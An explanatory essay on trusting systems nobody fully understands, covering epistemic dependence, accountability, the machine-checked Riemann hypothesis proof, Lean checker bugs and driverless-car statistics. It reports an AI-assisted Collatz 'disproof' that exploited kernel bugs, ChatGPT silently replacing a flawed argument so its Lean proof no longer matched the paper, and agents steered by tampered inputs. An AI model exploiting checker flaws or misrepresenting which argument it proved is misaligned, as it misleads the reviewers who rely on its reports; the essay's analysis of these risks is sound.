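# Trusting systems that no one fully understands, and where people must remain accountable for validating them

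## What it means to trust a system no one fully understands

People depend every day on systems that no single person could fully explain, such as the telephone network, payment systems, aircraft and laptop operating systems. Artificial intelligence (AI) has added programs whose inner workings even their makers cannot fully understand. Philosophers have long asked when it is reasonable to act on what one cannot check. Engineers face a more practical version of the question. They ask what someone must establish about a system before other people's money, health or liberty depends on it, and who is accountable for having established it.

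In early 2026, as AI models wrote more and more code, software engineers argued about whether people should build systems they do not understand. Lorin Hochstein, an engineer who writes the blog Surfing Complexity, collected the positions in *Nobody knows how the whole system works* (2026). Simon Wardley, a writer on technology strategy, held that it is dangerous to build things without understanding how they work. Adam Jacob, a software entrepreneur, answered that AI has already changed ordinary programming, that it is too useful to go away, and that its benefits exceed its risks. Bruce Perens, an early leader of the open-source movement, thought that what Wardley feared had in some sense already happened, because many programmers fundamentally misunderstand the processors and operating systems their programs run on.

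Hochstein also cited Louis Bucciarelli, an engineering professor at MIT. In a 1994 book, Bucciarelli recalled a conference speaker who lamented that fewer than 20 percent of Americans knew how their telephone worked. Bucciarelli wondered whether the speaker knew, including how long-distance calls are routed, how algorithms suppress echo, how rival companies share one network, and what repair crews do at the top of a pole. Hochstein concluded that all four are right in their own ways, and that AI worsens a condition engineers have long lived with.

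That verdict is generous, and it overlooks a difference that several readers of the post noticed. One of them had worked in 1977 on an early all-digital telephone switch. The young programmers could not fit a century of telephone engineering into the elegant design they wanted, so their employer lent them a veteran named George. They asked him what happened with odd combinations of equipment, and he would think for a bit or check his binders, then tell them. The knowledge was disorganized, but the programmers had someone to ask. Another comment, which a fellow reader credited to Wardley, described how an executive who never looks at code relies on managers who once wrote it and on senior developers who review the juniors' work, so "comprehension still remains in the chain". With AI-written code, according to the comment, developers delegate the comprehension too.

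### Understanding that is scattered and understanding that is missing

The phrase "no one understands the whole system" can describe two situations. In one, every part has someone who understands it. Engineers arrange this deliberately. As Hochstein wrote in *The Demon of the Gaps* (2026), they split a system into components with well-defined interfaces so that people can work on one part without understanding the whole. When a component malfunctions, its users report the fault to people who understand it.

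Some systems have a part that nobody understands. A trained neural network is the standard example. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure adjusts automatically until the outputs fit the examples. Engineers understand the procedure and the arithmetic, but nobody chose the individual numbers for a reason, so there is no one to ask why a particular input led to a particular output. Researchers can recover fragments of what goes on inside the network, but no one has a complete account.

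Code that an AI model writes falls between these two. It is ordinary program text that a competent engineer could read, but often no engineer has. An organisation can pay someone to read the code, but it cannot solve the problem that way for a billion parameters.

A system is *opaque* to a person who cannot follow its steps from input to output. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three causes of opacity in machine learning. A company or a state may keep the workings secret. The workings may be open to anyone but written in a technical language that most people never learned. Or the model may combine its inputs in a way that matches no reason a human would give, so that even a specialist with all the code and data cannot follow it. Disclosure solves the first problem and training (or hiring an expert) solves the second, but neither helps much with the third.

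The amount of computation is another reason no one fully understands some systems. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of it that bears on whether the result is justified. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person could not know all those elements, given the kind of being the person is. Humphreys argued that most computer simulations are essentially opaque because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce in practice. A team of scientists that divides up a long proof does not have this problem, since each member can still check a share.

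By this definition, opacity is relative to a person and a time. Code that is opaque to an engineer before she reads it may not be afterwards. People can also understand a program without being able to follow a run of it. Meteorologists may know every equation in a weather model and still be unable to retrace the billions of steps behind a forecast. Even a full record of the steps may not help. Humphreys borrowed an illustration from the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water. Nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature in its output, because those concepts do not appear at the level of single molecules.

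### The vocabulary, by way of a lift

*Reliance* means acting on the expectation that a system will do what is needed, whatever one thinks of its motives or whether it has any. *Trust* is reliance without checking each result oneself. A passenger who takes a lift to the seventh floor without ever inspecting the cable both relies on the lift and trusts it.

Many philosophers would object to saying that people trust a system. On the view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* treats as dominant, people place trust in other people, and its distinguishing feature is that it can be betrayed. A broken alarm clock disappoints its owner but does not betray anyone. C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* argues that people can trust objects too. Nguyen takes climbers literally when they say they trust a rope, because they have stopped questioning whether it is reliable.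 Someone who tests the ground at every step while crossing a field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but does not trust it. Nguyen's sense of trust is close to the one needed for machines, where the practical question is usually whether a person may stop checking. The older view also accounts for something important, which is that after a failure, people look for someone who let them down.

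Trust is *justified* when there is good evidence that the system, or the people accountable for it, deserve it. The encyclopedia distinguishes justified trust from trust in something that is in fact trustworthy. For example, a passenger may have good reason to trust a lift that then gets stuck between floors.

A lift's *specification* states in writing what the lift is supposed to do: carry eight people, stop level with each floor, and hold its position if the power fails. *Verification* means checking that the lift meets the specification, for example by loading the car with weights and cutting the power. *Validation* means checking that the lift, and the specification itself, are fit for what the people who depend on them need. Suppose the car is too shallow for a stretcher. The lift passes every test because nobody wrote stretchers into the specification, and the omission goes unnoticed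 until an ambulance crew needs the lift. Verification could not have caught this, because it takes the specification as given.

Suppose the owner pays for a second inspection, but the second inspector borrows the first one's faulty load gauge. Two inspectors have signed the certificate, but the building has effectively been checked only once because both relied on the same gauge. Checks are *independent* when they don't tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

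That leaves *accountability*, which the political scientist Mark Bovens defined in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If the lift drops and its electronic controller fails to apply the brake, the owner and the inspector who signed the certificate may have to explain themselves to a regulator or a court, but the controller will not, although it was the last thing that could have prevented the accident.

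### Other people's reasons

An elevator passenger could not assess the inspector's measurements even if they were posted beside the buttons. Most of what anyone believes similarly rests on evidence they cannot assess, according to the philosopher John Hardwig, whose *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) is the standard statement of the point. Suppose A has evidence for some proposition *p*. B lacks that evidence and perhaps could not understand it, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe *p*, because A has spent years on the matter. Hardwig concluded that B's belief in *p* is rational. People who insisted on thinking everything through for themselves would hold cruder and less tested beliefs than people who defer. Calling deference irrational would also imply, oddly, that the members of a society become less rational as the society learns more.

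Hardwig acknowledged that this is uncomfortable. B can ask a third person, C, whether A is competent, but that only lengthens the chain of reliance, which must still end with someone who has the evidence. In Hardwig's account, B's reasons concern A's competence and add nothing to the case for *p*.

Hardwig's main example was a physics paper with 99 authors on an experiment with short-lived "charmed" particles. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups then divided the analysis, and one of them spent about 60 person-years analyzing roughly a third of the data. All this work yielded 47 events. Hardwig reported that many of the authors would not know how a given number in the article had been produced. Because they were all experimentalists, none of them could have made the changes to theory that the result might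 require.

Hardwig gave a schematic example. One researcher knows *m* and another knows *n*. A third takes *m* on the first one's word and knows that *m* implies *o*. A fourth takes *n* and *o* from the others and knows that together they imply *p*. If there is no other way to establish *p*, no one has all the evidence for it. Either a person can know something without having the evidence, or the community knows *p* although no individual in it does. Hardwig left readers to choose the conclusion they found more acceptable.

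*Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, a reply to Hardwig, rejects the claim that B has no evidence for *p*, arguing that B does have evidence if B has good reason to think that A has good reason to believe *p*. The disagreement matters a good deal once a machine takes A's place. If Hardwig is right, there may be nobody who holds the evidence for a particular output when a chain of reliance ends in a neural network. But if a record of correct answers counts as evidence for the next one, the chain can end in a test result.

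A more practical objection is that Hardwig's experts are people. Josiah Dykstra, a security researcher, raised this in *Accountable partial understanding* (2026). Dykstra granted that nobody inspects a colleague's neurons and that large systems have long been too complex for any one person to understand. But a colleague who signs off on a change can be questioned and punished, and has professional and legal duties. When an AI agent approves a change, nobody is responsible unless someone has designed a process that makes them so. Agents also produce far more than review meetings and audits, which are paced for human work, can handle. Outsiders can steer an agent by tampering with the material it reads. And people tend to show when they are out of their depth, whereas AI systems write about as fluently whether or not they have good grounds for what they say.

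Dykstra argued that institutions took centuries to build the safeguards that make relying on strangers tolerable, and that software agents arrive without them. Dykstra did not claim that delegating to people is safe, since groupthink and disloyal insiders are old problems. The lack of safeguards weakens the analogy between experts and machines more than it damages Hardwig's argument. Anyone relying on an expert always needed good reasons to believe that the expert had done the work, and licences, reputations and the threat of disgrace supplied many of them. Hardwig also let the layperson refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. A program has no career to protect, but the firm that sells it has a stake in the outcome, so a layperson can still distrust the firm for that reason.

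### Three answers

One view is that such trust is justified only when it rests on understanding. Scientific American's *How Can We Trust AI If We Don’t Know How It Works* gives the popular version, arguing that trust depends on predicting what another will do and expecting it to do what it should, and that people can do neither with a system whose reasons they cannot inspect. A weaker version, in the comment credited to Wardley, is that not everyone has to understand, but someone in the chain must, or must at least be able to recover the understanding when something breaks. On either version, a part that no one can explain weakens the case for relying on the whole, however well it has performed so far.

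Others hold that trust needs evidence of reliability, and that understanding is only one way of getting it. People used thermometers with confidence long before most of them could have explained how one works. Humphreys noted that philosophers have never settled whether the user of a scientific instrument must know what happens between input and output. In Nguyen's example, a climber wondering about an old rope wants to know what that rope has been through, and the manufacturer's good intentions are irrelevant. Philosophers of computing have developed this view into a theory called computational reliabilism. Anyone who holds it has to say how much evidence is enough, whether the evidence came from conditions like those in which the system will be used next, and who gathered it.

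The remaining answer is based on the expectation that any system will sometimes fail, so it relies on institutions that can find and correct errors. Dykstra's proposal takes this approach. He accepts partial understanding if someone has stated its limits and assumptions, others can inspect the evidence, a named party is responsible, the remaining unknowns are visible, people can act on what they learn, and all of this stays current as the system changes. Some lawyers and engineers add that a person can delegate the work but not the accountability for it. On this view, it matters most that a person harmed by a wrong result can challenge it before someone with the power to correct it and the duty to listen.

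## The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no person can read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked it out with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and published it as 17 million lines of computer code. A day later the people who maintain the software for checking such code certified the proof as correct, although nobody had read it through. If trust must rest on understanding, they should not have certified it.

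Reading a proof doesn't always settle whether it is correct, though. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is that no way of packing spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. Twelve referees spent four years checking it and ended up "99%" sure, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. Hales then started a project to check the proof by machine, which ran from January 2003 to August 2014.

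### How a proof checker works

Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft Research in 2013, is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A large part of Lean expands an author's shorthand into very small steps. A much smaller program, the *kernel*, checks each step against fixed rules. De Moura says users need to trust only the kernel, not him or his automation.

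A short proof shows what the kernel does. Write S(n) for the number after n, so that 1 is S(0), 2 is S(1), and so on. Two rules define addition:

- Rule A: n + 0 = n
- Rule B: n + S(m) = S(n + m)

The proof that 2 + 2 = 4 then takes four steps:

1. 2 + 2 = S(2 + 1), by rule B, because 2 is S(1).
2. S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)), by rule B, because 1 is S(0).
3. S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)), by rule A.
4. S(S(2)) = 4, because S(2) is 3 and S(3) is 4.

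A checker compares each line of a proof with the rule that line cites. In line 3, it finds 2 + 0, which matches the left side of rule A with 2 in place of n, and confirms that the author replaced 2 + 0 with 2. If the author had written 3 instead, no rule would match and the checker would reject the proof. This procedure requires no understanding of numbers and is the same for every line, even the ten millionth.

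A false result could still get through in three ways. The kernel might have a bug that makes it skip a line. Someone might change the *axioms*, the rules that a proof may use without proving them. If rule A read n + 0 = S(n), the same four steps would give 2 + 2 = 5. Or someone might define the symbol "5" as the number after 3 and then correctly prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Trusting a long proof therefore means trusting the kernel, the axioms and the statement, almost regardless of the proof's length.

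Lean's kernel does this matching by checking types, which programmers already know from compilers. A compiler commonly checks, for example, that a function expecting a number does not receive text. *microlean macrolean* describes a correspondence in which each mathematical statement is a type and each proof is a program of that type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. The kernel checks the proof by checking the program's type.

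### A day of checking

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published four questions to ask about any proof "checked in Lean". Is the statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a fault in Lean? The certifiers answered them in order in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib is the library of definitions and theorems that Lean users share.

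*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records much of the work at MIT. All 175,187 modules (a module is one file of code) had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. By about 18:17, a tool had rechecked every module with Lean's kernel. The main theorems depended on three axioms, all standard in Lean. One lets mathematicians treat two statements as equal if each implies the other. Another lets them pick an element from any nonempty collection. The third lets them treat objects as equal after grouping them as equivalent. If Alpöge or Claude had assumed the hypothesis itself somewhere in the 17 million lines, it would have appeared as a fourth axiom.

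Lean code can run arbitrary instructions, so malicious code anywhere in a project can spoil the verification, as cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) warned. The certifiers therefore exported the proof to a file of about 61.6 billion bytes, which contains the individual proof steps and no executable code. Separately written checkers then read that file. One of them, nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, accepted it after 27 minutes and 42 seconds. Another, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds. A third, lean4lean, checked the compiled modules one at a time. It stopped on five of them when it reached its default step limit, and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit.

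Lean's official kernel was slower because it uses only one processor thread. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that Sutherland's two runs of this kernel on the exported file had not finished by 22 November, although the kernel had already accepted every module separately. The communities' statement of 21 November lists the official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, so the statement may refer to someone else's run. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export file.

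### The statement, and who vouched for it

None of these programs could determine whether the theorem was the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number *s* (a number with a real and an imaginary part) and returns another. Mathlib defines the hypothesis as the statement that if zeta of *s* is zero, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is ½.

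Without the first exception, the statement would be false, because zeta is zero at −2. The statement also excludes 1 because zeta is undefined there, but Lean requires a function to return a value for every input. A mistake in the definition of zeta could do more damage. If the faulty function were never zero, the statement would be trivially true, and the kernel would accept a very short proof.

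To catch such a mistake, someone has to know what mathematicians have meant by the hypothesis since 1859 and judge whether the formal sentence means the same thing. This is validation, and the formal sentence is the specification. A program can compare two formal sentences, but the meaning that the specification has to capture comes from papers, textbooks and mathematicians' practice.

The evidence here was unusually good. Mathlib contributors had added a formal statement of the hypothesis years before anyone had a proof, "just for fun", as they noted in *feat (number_theory/zeta_function): relate to Dirichlet series*. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025), a journal article, described the statement and the theory around it. Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted the definition. After Alpöge's release, community members put Mathlib's statement in a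 separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that the new theorem matched it. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, Sutherland also tested whether the theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

The amount of reading was manageable too. In *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, pengowray mapped the modules and found that two of the 175,187 contain the whole claim. One states four propositions, and the other proves them, along with Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, by citing theorems from the remaining modules.

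The certificate carries the names of the two communities and the endorsement of two organisations, the Mathlib Initiative and the Lean FRO, a non-profit that develops Lean, but no individual signed it. Sutherland put his name to his log, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo put his to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which explains why the formal theorems mean what they should. Both ran their checks with Claude Code, a programming tool made by the company whose model had helped write the proof. Relying on that tool alone would be a serious weakness, but Rubinstein published his scripts and Sutherland published the exported proof, with digital fingerprints of the files, so a sceptic can repeat the checks with other tools.

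Alpöge released, in his words, "a complete argument before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", as Mint (2026) reported. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* sets out the traditional principle that specific authors take credit for a result and responsibility for its correctness. Alpöge can be questioned about how he and Claude found the proof, and he bears the embarrassment if it fails. But he can't explain every step on request, as a referee would normally ask an author to do.

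### A shorter proof, and the work of understanding it

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said no human understood it yet. Only one of the proof's files contained any comments, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a proof he had rewritten with several colleagues and Claude. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, and a more readable one has about 300,000. Sernau described expanding the definitions into one long, flat proof, looking for simplifications, and condensing the result again. Some parts needed new arguments. Claude wrote all the code. Rubinstein found that the compact edition proves exactly the same five theorems, and six kernels accepted it. At that point no mathematician had read even the compact edition from beginning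 to end.

However, people had begun to work out the ideas. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Naskręcki, 2026) outlines the argument in three stages. The first uses arithmetic to establish an upper bound on certain sums over the primes. The second uses analysis to show from this bound that the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than ½. The third uses the function's symmetry to rule out nontrivial zeros with real part less than ½, so all the nontrivial zeros must have real part exactly ½. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first stage.

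Rubinstein's attempt at a human-readable account, which he drafted with Claude and two other AI tools, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It still rested on thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of them proved outright in the text. The machine-checked proof has no such gaps, so the theorem is not in doubt, but a person would have to take those hypotheses from the code to follow the argument.

### The Collatz "disproof"

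The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, produced with AI assistance. The official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda.

The disproof was worthless because it exploited a bug in each checker. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, which skybrian excerpted on a web forum, the Lean developers explained that the official kernel skipped a necessary check on one kind of definition. Nanoda made that check but missed an unrelated one. The old version of nanoda would accept whatever the official kernel failed to inspect in the disproof.

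On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers posted a fix an hour later. In the release notes for Lean (2026), they urged anyone who might receive malicious proofs to update both checkers, and promised more testing and more independently written kernels. The corrected release came out almost four months before Alpöge's proof, which used a later version.

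Using several checkers is supposed to prevent this kind of failure. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* says that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. That is a fair assumption about honest mistakes, which are unlikely to fall exactly where two programs are both weak. It is less safe when an AI system can try huge numbers of candidate proofs and keep any that pass, since the search may find where the weaknesses overlap. Kumar thought the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug, which someone else had found and fixed a week before.

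Checkers can also share a bug. Lean4lean had the same fault as the official kernel because its author had copied the design of that part. The developers' notes for a later version of Lean describe another case, in which nanoda and the official kernel accepted the same bogus proof but lean4lean probably would not have. A different checker provided the useful second opinion in each case, which is a good argument for running all of them. AI models that judge other models' work may share blind spots in a similar way.

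### A paper and a proof that do not match

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down by producing infinite speeds. It released a paper in ordinary mathematical English and a Lean proof that had passed the checker. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, showed that the Lean proof does not confirm the paper, though a reader would naturally assume it does.

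They began with a school-level example. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The true theorem is that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a wrong proof of it, in which they factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claimed that both factors are nonnegative. This factorisation is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, but p(0) is 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The square cannot be negative, and x + 1 is not negative when x is at least −1, so the theorem follows.

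The researchers gave the wrong proof to ChatGPT-6 and asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT found the right factors without saying so and returned a correct proof, which Lean accepted. Anyone who saw only the wrong argument and was told that "the Lean version compiles" would have wrongly concluded that the argument was correct.

In such a task, the AI system revises its code until Lean accepts it as a proof of the theorem. No step tests whether the code follows the original reasoning. If that reasoning is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

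The OpenAI paper differs from the Lean code in subtler ways. One lemma concerns functions on a torus, which can be pictured as a square whose opposite edges are joined. Given a function F, the task is to find another function whose rate of change in one fixed direction is F, and to bound the size of that solution. In the paper, bounding the solution and its first m derivatives requires bounds on F and its first m + 4 derivatives. The closest result in the Lean code requires bounds on F and its first m + 5 derivatives.

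The extra derivative comes from the way the two arguments add up an infinite series. Both split F into waves, each with a frequency k. To recover the solution from F, one divides each wave by a number that may be small, which can enlarge it by a factor of about 1 + |k|. Taking m derivatives can enlarge it by m more such factors. On the other side, each derivative of F that is under control shrinks the wave by one factor. With m + 4 derivatives of F, the balance is

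m + 1 − (m + 4) = −3,

so the terms shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³. In two dimensions the number of frequencies at a distance of about r from zero grows in proportion to r. Their total contribution is therefore about r × 1/r³, or 1/r², and adding those up over all r gives a finite sum. The Lean proof uses terms that shrink with the fourth power instead. That sum is finite as well, but the fourth power has to be paid for with one more derivative of F: (m + 1) + 4 = m + 5.

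A result that assumes more about F is weaker, so the Lean code does not prove the estimate in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues found a second passage, about pressure in the fluid, where the paper and the Lean code differ in both the bound and the method.

The theorem still stands because the kernel checked the Lean proof from the axioms to the final statement without relying on the paper. The functions in the lemma are smooth, meaning they have derivatives of every order, so a fifth extra derivative is always available. The rest of the Lean proof uses the bounds that the code proves. Bastounis and colleagues agree that the code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI acknowledged that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

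No machine has checked the paper's own argument, so a mathematician who wanted to use the four-derivative estimate in other work would have to check it in the ordinary way. There may be no general way for another program to compare the code with the paper. Bastounis and colleagues argue that faithful translation is in general harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve. Their result covers every possible mathematical text, so a specialist could still judge one short statement, and a program could still be useful on many ordinary ones.

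In *Unit*, Coquand (2026) presents a checker that lists the definitions it had to open at each step. A reader can compare this list with the steps of the written argument, and any entry the argument doesn't explain is a reason to look closer. But Coquand acknowledges that the list and the written steps can agree even when the underlying arguments differ.

### An older dispute about unreadable proofs

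In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis published *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, which attacked the idea that formal proofs could make software trustworthy. They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues have read the proof, explained it to one another, simplified it and used it in other work, which tends to expose errors, and not because a chain of symbols is flawless. Machine-made proofs about programs, they said, are so long and dull that nobody will discuss them, so they never go through the process that would justify believing them.

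The events of 2026 suggest that people can justifiably accept a proof they have not read. Ordinary referees could not have examined 17 million lines, but the checkers did it in hours. Formal checking may also reduce a weakness in how mathematicians usually decide which proofs to accept. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) reports that they can't verify everything they build on, so they tend to rely on people they know and journals they trust. They can rely on a formal proof wherever it was published.

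Much of the social process survived, but its focus changed. People had argued over the definition of zeta and attacked the kernels. Within five days of the release they had a simpler proof, and others were trying to explain it. Institutions still expect some of this process. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) noted that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. The institute's rules call for publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

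De Millo and his co-authors were writing about software, where one of their objections has weakened less. They expected the specification of a real program to be nearly as long and untidy as the program itself. The Riemann hypothesis fits on one line, and specialists had years to examine it. A hospital's record system has no one-line specification, so even with a proof that the system meets its specification, people would have far more to validate.

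The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko raised a different problem the same year, in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions have the same colour. Their proof needed a computer to work through well over a thousand cases, too many for a person to check by hand. Tymoczko held that a proof should be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can look it over and verify it. He argued that accepting this proof meant accepting that some mathematical knowledge rests on a kind of experiment.

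Tymoczko illustrated the point with Martian mathematicians who revere a genius named Simon. At first they check Simon's proofs. Later Simon announces results whose proofs are too long to check, and "Simon says" becomes an accepted form of argument. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form, and that any difference lies in the evidence that the computer is reliable.

He was right that the evidence is partly empirical. Sutherland's log records the observation that a particular machine ran a particular program and finished at 19:05:45 UTC without reporting an error, and a hardware fault could in principle have spoiled that result. The comparison with Simon is weaker, because mathematicians did not take Claude's word for anything. The kernel applies the same tests whoever wrote the proof, and anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the check. In Hardwig's terms, the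 chain of reliance now ends in a test that strangers can repeat, rather than in one expert's own grasp of the evidence.

### A program on paper and a program on a machine

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer distinguished two things that are both called programs. One is an abstract object, like an algorithm on paper, about which people can prove theorems. The other is a physical process in a machine with a compiler, an operating system and chips. A proof about the first does not guarantee how the second will behave, and evidence about that behaviour can only come from experience.

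*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a bug from September 2026 that illustrates Fetzer's gap. The bug was in an operation that extracts part of a text string. If someone requests one byte at an extremely distant position, the operation should return an empty string according to its logical definition, but the compiled code returned the entire string. Using an optional Lean feature that lets a proof rely on the results of compiled code, the company derived that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Because anything follows from a contradiction, they could then "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

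The kernel was not at fault, and the false proof was easy to recognise because relying on compiled code adds an axiom, which appeared in the theorem's list of dependencies. Alpöge's proof used a version of Lean that still had the bug, but it depended only on the three standard axioms, so it could not have exploited the bug this way. The Lean developers merged a fix for the memory error in about three hours and closed the remaining mismatch five days after the report.

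The list of axioms can expose a proof that relies on the compiler. But every kernel is a compiled program running on a physical chip, and the list can't reveal a fault in the compiler or the chip that the kernel depends on. Using kernels written in different programming languages and running them on different computers makes it less likely that one such fault affects every check, though the evidence this provides comes from experience, as Fetzer said it would.

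### Checkers that come with their own proofs

A kernel is a program, so someone can try to prove that it never accepts a false theorem. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a checker for Lean, written in Lean, and proves parts of it correct. Before the proof was complete, the work uncovered a bug that would have let a false proof through. But lean4lean was also one of the checkers with the Collatz bug, so proving some parts of a checker correct gives little assurance about the rest.

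Con-leche and con-ron, two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one. These proofs address the worry that Lean's logic itself is flawed, which adding more kernels cannot do because every faithful kernel would inherit the flaw. The guarantee holds relative to set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A proof that a checker is sound must therefore assume at least as much as the checker's logic does.

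The soundness proof also needs a checker, and the checker it describes still runs on a real machine. These worries are small in practice. Mathematicians have used set theory for a century, and to mislead us, a hardware error would have to produce the same wrong result on several computers running different programs. The chain of checks ends in assumptions that the rest of mathematics already makes, though it does not give certainty.

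A proof that the checker works also depends on stating the claim correctly. "This checker cannot accept a false proof" has to be written as a formal sentence, and its definitions of "accept" and "false" could be subtly wrong. A kernel can confirm that the sentence follows from the axioms, but someone still has to read the definitions and decide whether they describe what a mathematician means by a checker that works.

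## Driverless cars and what a driving record can show

Lean's kernel could check the Riemann proof because mathematicians had put the claim into one formal sentence. Nobody has done that for safe driving, and the neural networks in a driverless car do not work in steps that a reader could check line by line. People deciding whether to trust such a car mostly have to rely on its driving record.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has the longest record. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than local human drivers would have had over the same distance. In November California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard". Both judgements can be right, because the 82 percent figure is based on past crashes on city streets and the regulator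 was worried about possible crashes on freeways.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a machine has the same probability p of failing on every trial, and one trial does not affect the next. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the more surprising a long clean run would be. To find how large p could be before the run becomes hard to believe, set that chance at 5 percent:

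(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, statisticians say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below 3/n. At any higher rate, fewer than one in 20 runs of that length would be free of failures. For example, 300 lift rides without a failure show, with 95 percent confidence, that the lift fails less than once in 100 rides. It may fail far less often, but 300 rides are too few to show that.

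By the same rule, showing that a car's failure rate is below r per mile takes about 3/r miles of driving without a failure. Kalra and Paddock applied this to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so test cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) without a death to show that their rate is lower. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

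A death during the test lengthens it but does not prove that the car is worse than people. Let m be the number of deaths that human drivers would cause, on average, over the same distance. At the human rate, the chance of seeing no deaths is e⁻ᵐ, the chance of seeing at most one is e⁻ᵐ(1 + m), and the chance of seeing at most two is e⁻ᵐ(1 + m + m²/2). Setting each chance to 5 percent and solving for m gives the distances below.

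| Deaths during the test | m | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |

Driving these distances would only show that the car is no deadlier than people. Showing that it is somewhat safer can take many more miles. If driverless cars caused 20 percent fewer deaths than people, they would cause about 43 deaths over 5 billion miles instead of 54. A count of 43 commonly varies by six or seven through luck alone, so a gap of 11 is barely large enough to be convincing. Kalra and Paddock estimated that 5 billion miles would give a 50 percent chance of detecting the improvement, and that an 80 percent chance would take 11 billion. They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale.

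A large improvement is easier to detect than a small one, and injuries are far more common than deaths, so Waymo's record already provides a good deal of evidence about injuries.

### How Waymo compares itself with people

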